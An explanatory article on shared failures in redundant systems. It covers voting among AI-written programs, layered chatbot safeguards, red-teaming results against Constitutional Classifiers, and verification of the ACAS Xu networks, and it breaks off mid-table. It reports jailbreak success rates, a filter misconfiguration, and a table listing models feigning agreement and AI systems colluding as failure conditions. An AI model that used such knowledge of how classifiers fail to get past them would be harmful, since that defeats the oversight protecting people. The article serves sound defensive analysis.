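On that interpretation, the shared fault accounts for 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and voting reduces that number only to 131. Other faults account for the remaining 230, and voting removes nearly all of those failures. Most of the 230 come from the single worst program, which the others easily outvote.

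Adding more programs would lower the failure rate only slowly. If 18 programs in every 48 have the fault, a vote among 11 would still fail about 81 times per million.

A system that can stop safely would do better to stop whenever its programs disagree, as the Swedish signals did. A wrong answer would then get through only if all three programs had the shared fault, as in 816 of the groups. This would reduce undetected failures from 131 per million to about 20, but the system would stop on about one input in 1,000. This approach suits a railway signal better than an aircraft's flight controls.

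### Zero failures in a million tests

In the simulation, 11,844 of the 17,296 three-program groups never failed. Of these, 10,296 contained at least two programs that had never failed individually, so the majority was always correct. Only the other 1,548 avoided failure even though at least two of their programs had failed individually. A developer who picked one program at random had a 56% chance of getting one with no failures. Picking three at random and having them vote raised the chance of no failures to 68%.

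Choosing a good agent would have worked better. All 11 of the admitted programs from OpenAI Codex had perfect records.

By the 3/*n* rule, a group with no failures in a million tests could still fail three times per million tests. Knight and Leveson suggested that each test represents one unusual radar event, and that such a system might encounter one every ten minutes. On those assumptions, three failures per million events is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or 18,000 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

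Even that bound applies only to inputs like the randomly generated ones in the test. Real radar echoes may more often have the shapes that trigger a fault, and an enemy could create such echoes deliberately. The short acceptance test gives even less protection, because a program with the shared fault has a 92% chance of passing all 200 cases.

The tests also cannot reveal a mistake that a program shares with the reference program. Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake very unlikely in their experiment, but it would make any program that shared it look more reliable than it was.

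### Where the shared mistakes came from

Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

The smallest circle containing the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, because the points are nearly in a line. If the limit is 6, a program that wrongly uses the second circle will report that the points do not fit when they do. The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, which makes the mistake easier to miss.

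Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. For this mistake, their evidence suggests that the passage was difficult more than unclear, since the specification plainly states the condition as whether the points can be contained within or on a circle. Two other conditions are ambiguous because they involve the angle formed by three points, which can be measured in either direction under the specification. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs must compare numbers to only six significant digits, so the two directions give different answers in borderline cases. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, although their reading of the specification was reasonable.

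Knight and Leveson denied that ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the shared faults in their experiment. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed problems in it. Shape of Code notes that people often blame a common specification for shared errors, but that no known published study tests this.

The remedy for a shared fault depends on its cause. Clearer wording in the specification can settle how to measure an angle, but a programmer who misunderstands circles may need a worked example with three points nearly in a line. Comparing many inexpensive programs is a good way to find both kinds of problem, because the inputs on which they disagree show where to look. Ron and colleagues propose using shared faults to find and repair ambiguous passages automatically.

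But N-version programming won't catch mistaken requirements, the main worry in aviation, if the specification states them clearly. Three faithful versions of Boeing's original MCAS would all have pushed the nose down, so comparing them would have revealed no error.

### Which differences help

Instead of hoping that separate teams will happen to differ, a developer can make them use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to cover this. If method A fails on input *x* with probability *θ*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and method B with probability *θ*<sub>B</sub>(*x*), then

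$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails on half of all even numbers and no odd ones, while method B fails on half of all odd numbers and no even ones. Each fails on a quarter of inputs, but they never fail together, whereas independent methods with the same failure rates would both fail on 6.25% of inputs. As Littlewood observes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, deliberately different methods can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones.

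Two studies from July 2026 tested which differences among AI-written programs improve voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, varied the programming language and the prompt, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%.

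The researchers also calculated how much of the gain expected under independence each kind of group achieved:

| Group of three programs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% |

Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The best pairing of models reached 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time.

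Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. A developer who saw only the test results might have thought the programs were more varied than they were.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, found larger benefits from changing the language. They studied pairs of programs for three small mathematical tasks and counted a failure only when both programs were wrong. That measure suits a system where either program can trigger a safe shutdown, but not a majority vote among three programs, where two wrong programs are enough to cause a failure.

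On one task, researchers paired AI-written C++ and Java programs that each failed about once in 20,000 inputs on average. The pairs were about 44,000 times more reliable than single programs. Independent failures would have made them only 20,000 times more reliable, but the theory allows pairs to do better than that. Pairs of human-written C++ and Java programs at the same reliability level were only 193 times more reliable than single programs. The researchers warn that a single remaining type of fault may dominate estimates for such reliable programs and make them misleading.

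Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one also worked well, because the two often failed on different inputs. On one task, about 43% of human programs failed on a large set of inputs, compared with only 2.5% of programs from commercial models. On another task, with programs that failed once in 100,000 inputs, a mixed pair was 407 times more reliable than a single program, compared with 212 times for two human programs and 119 times for two AI programs. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have been 100,000 times more reliable. The human programs were written before programmers routinely used AI, so the advantage of mixed pairs may be smaller for code written today.

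Writing programs in different languages may not stop them from failing together. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, and 81 of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language probably helps when the faults come from the language itself, such as how it stores large numbers, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding of geometry. Different models can share that misunderstanding too, so a developer needs to measure which programs fail together and cannot infer it from the language or model used.

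### Models voting on answers

Developers also ask several models the same question and take the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The most common answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

The vote did beat the average model, which scored about 75%. If 15 models with that score made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with 15 models and four options, some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

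Part of the problem was that weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Some shared errors also came from the questions. A few of the hardest asked about a legal document that the researchers had not given the models, so adding another model without the document would not have helped.

Choosing the models more carefully can reduce shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by collecting their answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measuring how well pairs of answers compressed together. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, much as a file containing two copies of a document compresses to little more than one copy does. The researchers corrected for length and for how often each character appears.

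Models that differed more by this measure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen using the measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not have the same benefit.

The measure does not require anyone to know the right answers, so a developer could use it to choose models for tasks that are hard to grade. But Tieman and Markou tested it only on questions with fixed answers, and the measure may not predict which AI agents will make the same mistakes when they use tools over many steps.

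## Several layers of safeguards around a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots use defence in depth, with different kinds of safeguard one after another. The first is usually safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate and often smaller AI models, check what the user writes and what the chatbot replies. The company also looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations and can close an account.

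Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists real-time classifiers, "offline" monitoring of past conversations, access controls and rewards for reporting weaknesses among its protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic said that some customers can use its models without the classifiers after being vetted by staff, and that contractors watch public forums and black markets for signs of new attacks or leaked login details. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes operations the company disrupted over the previous eight months, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Real-time classifiers can prevent a harmful answer, whereas monitoring and account closures mostly prevent further ones.

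### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented classifiers of this kind. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may discuss. For example, the chatbot may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each rule, and software translates and rewords them and adds known kinds of attack. The classifiers learn from these examples. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

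One classifier checks the user's message. Another scores the reply after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful, and cuts the reply off if the score gets too high. Both classifiers learned from the same rules, so if the rules omit a dangerous subject, both will probably miss it.

The researchers tested a prototype by inviting people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on nearly any harmful question in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

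To see what each layer contributed, the researchers replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The figure for the unguarded model is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions so much that the answers were harmless. Safety training let through seven in eight of the attacks that would have worked without it. The input classifier let through one in seven of those, and the output classifier let through one in four of the remainder. Multiplying these fractions is valid even if the layers are not independent, because each fraction covers only the attacks that got past the earlier layers. But the result applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample.

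The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved version reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. The same article says that a bug bounty, a public offer of rewards for breaking the system, found one universal jailbreak against this first generation.

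### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system in stages. They first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the question. This catches replies that look harmless on their own, but it increased compute use by half.

To reduce computation, a small classifier checks everything first and passes only what looks suspicious to the large one. According to the paper, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a fast filter that picks out dangerous topics. In the final version of the paper's system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the chatbot's own network produces as it writes. Because the network computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

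| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs less extra computation than earlier ones, and Anthropic puts its overhead at about 1%. The gain in security is less certain. A serious weakness here means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests,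 which makes the results harder to compare.

How much refusals fell depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but this compares 0.38% of conversations with 0.05% of queries. Measured against the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, the drop is about a third. At 1,000 queries a second, a 0.05% rate would still mean 43,200 refusals a day.

Checking in two stages saves money but does not provide defence in depth. The large classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so a harmful exchange escapes if either stage misses it. The probe therefore has to flag exchanges even on weak evidence of harm. It flags 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses only about one in 110 of those exchanges.

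The probe does provide diversity for the exchanges it passes on. The system averages its score with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that these two scores agreed less closely on attacks than the scores of two ordinary classifiers, and that averaging them stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks on which they reported the result, which makes it look somewhat better than it is, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The comparison covers only attacks that people had already thought of.

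### The stack in late 2026

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, queries flagged by its classifiers went to a less capable model instead of simply being refused, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The weaker model is the safe state, much as stopping is for a car. A false alarm inconveniences the user less than if the query were refused, so the company can tolerate more false alarms.

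At launch, Fable 5's classifiers diverted almost every question about biology. This rule was crude, but a classifier can recognise a question's subject more easily than the asker's intentions. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules and cut these diversions by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The classifiers still divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and are deliberately set to block some questions that are very probably harmless, as a margin of safety.

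A stack can also fail without anyone attacking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a common-cause failure that lasted eleven months. About 50,000 contractors were using platforms to converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. By mistake, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content on those platforms and the logging that would have revealed the gap, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer.

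Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that they could not attribute to the company's own teams or to deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely to exist than it had thought. Better classifiers would not have helped, because the classifiers were not running. Regular test messages, the usual remedy for silent failures, would have exposed the fault if staff had sent them through every route to the model.

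Sharma and colleagues had found a similar but smaller fault. One attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the software around the classifier was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

### How much do the layers share?

Dung and Mai (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI safety depends heavily on whether different protections fail in the same conditions. If ten layers each fail one time in ten, independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, so nine of the layers add no protection.

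The paper compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Four of them train a model using human ratings, another AI's ratings, supervision by a weaker model, or debates between AIs before a human judge. A fifth alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. A sixth builds up a model's abilities from tasks that a person has split into easier parts. The last, "Scientist AI", is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. Dung and Mai asked which of these might fail under each of seven conditions:

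| Condition | Techniques vulnerable, out of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour learned in training generalises dangerously to new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early to feign agreement with human goals | 4 | 0 |
| Further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
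| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training under a weaker model's supervision share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and altering the model's internal representations complement each other much better, because at least one of the two appears to avoid each weakness except dangerous generalisation. Nobody knows whether they can be combined in practice.

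Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and theoretical. They reached their conclusions by argument, without measuring how often anything fails, and some are doubtful. For example, their table lists splitting up tasks as not vulnerable to models feigning agreement, but they write in the text that it may be. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing at the same time. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, so their analysis provides little evidence about whether classifiers and safety training fail together.

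The value of a new layer depends on how many attacks it stops that the existing layers miss. A layer that misses only one attack in ten adds nothing if the existing layers already stop everything it would catch, but one that misses half of all attacks, independently of the others, halves the number that get through.

### The beta-factor model

Real layers usually lie between full independence and perfect correlation. Nuclear engineers have long used a simple formula for this, the beta-factor model, to analyse backup equipment such as pumps and valves. It assumes that a fraction *b* of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is approximately

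$$P=bp+\big((1-b)p\big)^n$$

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every layer fails separately. With ten layers, *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09¹⁰, or about 3.5 in a hundred billion. The total is about one in a hundred, 100 million times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few layers:

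| Number of layers | Chance that all fail (*p* = 0.1, *b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.07% |
| 10 | 1.00% |

After the third layer, a designer gains almost nothing by adding more of the same kind and should instead look for causes of failure that the layers share. For layers this unreliable to reach a combined failure rate of one in a million, no more than one in 100,000 of their failures could have a shared cause.

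The model is crude because it does not allow for a cause that could disable, say, three layers out of ten. A bigger difficulty for chatbots is estimating *b*. Engineers can estimate it for pumps from records of past breakdowns, but nobody has comparable records for chatbot safeguards, and new models and attacks would soon make any such records outdated.

### Chance and an adversary

All these formulas treat failures as chance events. That is reasonable for a worn pump, and perhaps for ordinary users who stumble on a gap in a filter, but not for someone who is looking for the gap.

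Suppose a chatbot's layered safeguards let through one in a million random harmful requests. An attacker can try many requests and keep one that gets past every layer. Even if the layers fail independently on ordinary traffic, they will probably all fail again when the attacker repeats that request. If the attacker publishes it, thousands of people can use it the same day. The one-in-a-million rate then no longer applies, because the requests the safeguards receive are no longer random.

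Red-teaming found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. This rate measures how hard attackers had to search, not the probability that a harmful request succeeds, because an attacker can use a single weakness to get any number of harmful answers.

Searching for weaknesses is also getting faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that attacks its biological-weapons classifiers. The company compared the system with people in its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Defenders can use such a system to find weaknesses before release, but attackers may build their own. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

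ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing before Fable 5's launch had produced no universal jailbreak. People have nevertheless bypassed layered safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier then blocked one bypass technique in over 99% of cases.

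### What imperfect layers still buy

Layered safeguards with correlated weaknesses can still be worth having, because they make attacks slower, less useful and easier to notice. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the four universal jailbreaks against the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Most people who want a harmful answer will not spend that long, but the delay protects nobody once a successful attacker shares the jailbreak.

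Attacks that get past the safeguards can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two successful attacks to a difficult science test, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

A long project gives the safeguards more chances to interfere. Sharma and colleagues imagined an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a complicated process. Over ten steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak would work at nearly all of them, which is why the red-teaming concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

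Account-level detection limits how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying has a 95% chance of succeeding within about 300 attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance of losing the account. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. With ten accounts it rises to 62%, so the protection depends on making new accounts hard to get. These figures are invented and assume that attempts are independent, but they show how a layer that doesn't block any individual answer can still prevent most attacks from succeeding.

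Slowing an attacker down helps only if the company uses the extra time to respond. A bug bounty or a contractor watching black markets may reveal an attack while few people know it, and the company can then retrain its classifiers. Retraining can't take back an answer that somebody has already copied, so delay may not be enough when one good answer is all an attacker needs. Faster investigation can still interrupt attacks that unfold over many conversations. Anthropic aims to have software conduct such investigations with little or no human help by January 2027, starting with cyberattacks.

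## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, proved and guarded

The classifiers that safeguard a chatbot are neural networks that developers can only test. For much smaller networks, software can prove that a property holds for every input in a range, including untested ones. Researchers have done this most often with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

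### From one table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated in advance how good each possible manoeuvre would be in millions of situations, and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this table was too large for aircraft computers. The full version took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it out, it held five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per score. Computers already certified for aircraft could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

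Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The five scores are for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and for a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

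Julian and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the table. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, which was too slow for a system that may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine separation times and five previous advisories, with the other five quantities as inputs. Only one network has to run for each situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

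In simulations, the first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. After the researchers improved the training, the networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Even with ten million simulated encounters, that difference could easily be due to chance. The simulations also didn't cover every situation, and a network could behave badly in one that falls between those tested.

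### How to prove something about a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks. In their version, the advice with the lowest score is the best. The first property concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than the drone:

$$\rho\ge 55{,}947.691,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge 1{,}145,\quad v_{\text{int}}\le 60\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score for clear of conflict}\le 1{,}500$$

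Here *ρ* is the distance in feet (the limit is about 17 kilometres) and the speeds are in feet per second. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the three conditions but gives a score above 1,500. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A unit is therefore either "on" or "off", and in each state its output follows a linear formula. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula too, which standard methods can check quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

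A network with two units shows how verifiers get around this. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 4, and

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,3-x),\qquad y=2h_1+h_2$$

Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 7. The quickest check is to bound each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 3, so *y* is at most 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. This settles nothing, because it assumes that both units peak together, whereas *h*₁ peaks at *x* = 4 and *h*₂ at *x* = 0. Going through the combinations gives an exact answer:

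| State of the units | Values of *x* | Formula for *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ off, *h*₂ on | 0 to 1 | 3 − *x* | 3 |
| Both on | 1 to 3 | *x* + 1 | 4 |
| *h*₁ on, *h*₂ off | 3 to 4 | 2*x* − 2 | 6 |
| Both off | None | | |

The property holds. The stricter property that *y* never exceeds 5 is false, which anyone can confirm by running the network with *x* = 4.

The best current verifiers combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound. Here, a verifier might split on *h*₁ first. If *h*₁ is off, *x* is at most 1, so *h*₂ must be on and *y* is at most 3, which finishes that branch. If *h*₁ is on, *h*₂ is at most 2 and the quick bound on *y* is 8, which is still too high. The verifier then splits on *h*₂ and gets a quick bound of 6 in both halves, which completes the proof. In a large network, finishing a branch early can rule out an enormous number of combinations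 at once.

But a verifier may run out of time before it finds an answer. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

### What Reluplex found

Reluplex was the first verifier to handle networks of this size. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting units temporarily break the on-or-off rule and repairing them one at a time. It split a unit into two cases only after five repairs failed to settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the others.

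| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a bound | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
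| 5, 6, 9, 10. A particular piece of advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 89 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

The two properties were false for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex had found a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away.

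The ten properties also leave most situations uncovered. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Those situations make up about one 40-millionth of the possible inputs within the ranges of distance, angle and speed that the researchers used. They are especially dangerous, so the proof is more valuable than you would expect from their small share of the inputs. But for most of the networks only the first four properties apply, and together they cover less than a thousandth of the inputs.

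### Verification in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in this year's contest. Each problem paired a property with a network and had a limit of 116 seconds. The verifiers proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for the 41 it finished, though on older hardware.

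The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code.

The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property was that small changes to certain pixels of one picture would not change the label, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. Small changes leave most units either always on or always off, so there are few cases to check separately. Proving something about every state a machine might be in is much harder. The contest's problems of that kind involved controllers that must keep a system within safe limits, and their networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

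Other problems tested whether an object detector still finds an object when the image changes slightly, whether a drone's controller is stable, and whether an output always moves in the expected direction when an input rises. A new set of 50 problems tested properties of this last kind on the ACAS Xu networks, and all of the properties were false.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the contest's networks, trained this way to sort small photographs into ten categories, labelled 84% of them correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the network's label would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255 labelled 57% of the photographs correctly, and for 35% the label was proved to stay correct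 under those changes.

The contest problems closest to a chatbot safeguard involved two small classifiers, one that recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. The task in each problem was to determine whether a classifier would give the right answer for a whole family of rewordings. The two leading verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them the answer was no. However, another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only what happens after that. A proof for one range of numbers doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside it, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

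Proofs about language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for parts of the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, when its inputs change slightly. This is far from proving that a modern chatbot never gives dangerous instructions, a property nobody can yet state mathematically. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never report a false property as proved but may fail to prove a true one.

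Verifiers are software and can have bugs, so they belong to the proof's trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to hold but that the proof does not cover. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. False proofs are hard to catch. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 problems in a set about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the people who set those problems had removed those with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT's result therefore needs confirmation, especially since it made mistakes elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proof so that separate software can check it.

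### Rounding

Verifiers and networks both run on computers that round numbers, which causes two problems. The first is that rounding can introduce errors into the verifier's calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Some later verifiers allow for the largest error that rounding could cause.

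The second problem would remain even with a perfect verifier, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The proof is about a network that calculates exactly, but the network on the aircraft would round its results. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format gets 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The 64-bit format gives 1. The order of the operations can also change the result, and on parallel hardware that order can vary from run to run.

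Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers when run with a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

This attack requires someone who can tamper with the network and knows which computer will run it. Without an attacker, rounding normally changes the scores only slightly, and a proof with enough margin still holds. If a verifier proves that a strong left turn always beats "clear of conflict" by at least 0.1, and rounding never shifts a score by more than 0.01, then the turn still beats it on the real computer. Szász and colleagues argue that establishing the 0.01 limit takes much more computation than an ordinary proof, especially if the order of operations can vary. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after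 the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is instead aimed at guarantees for ordinary rounded arithmetic.

The contest's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues point out that a verifier could therefore receive credit for disproving a property that another had correctly proved. Under the 2026 rules, only an exact counterexample can overturn a proof.

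### Sensor error

An aircraft's sensors do not give exact positions, so ACAS Xu considers several positions where the intruder might be and gives each a weight. It then averages the scores for each possible piece of advice across those positions and chooses the advice with the best average. A proof about the network's advice for each position may not apply to advice chosen this way.

Suppose there are two equally likely positions, and lower scores are better:

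| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
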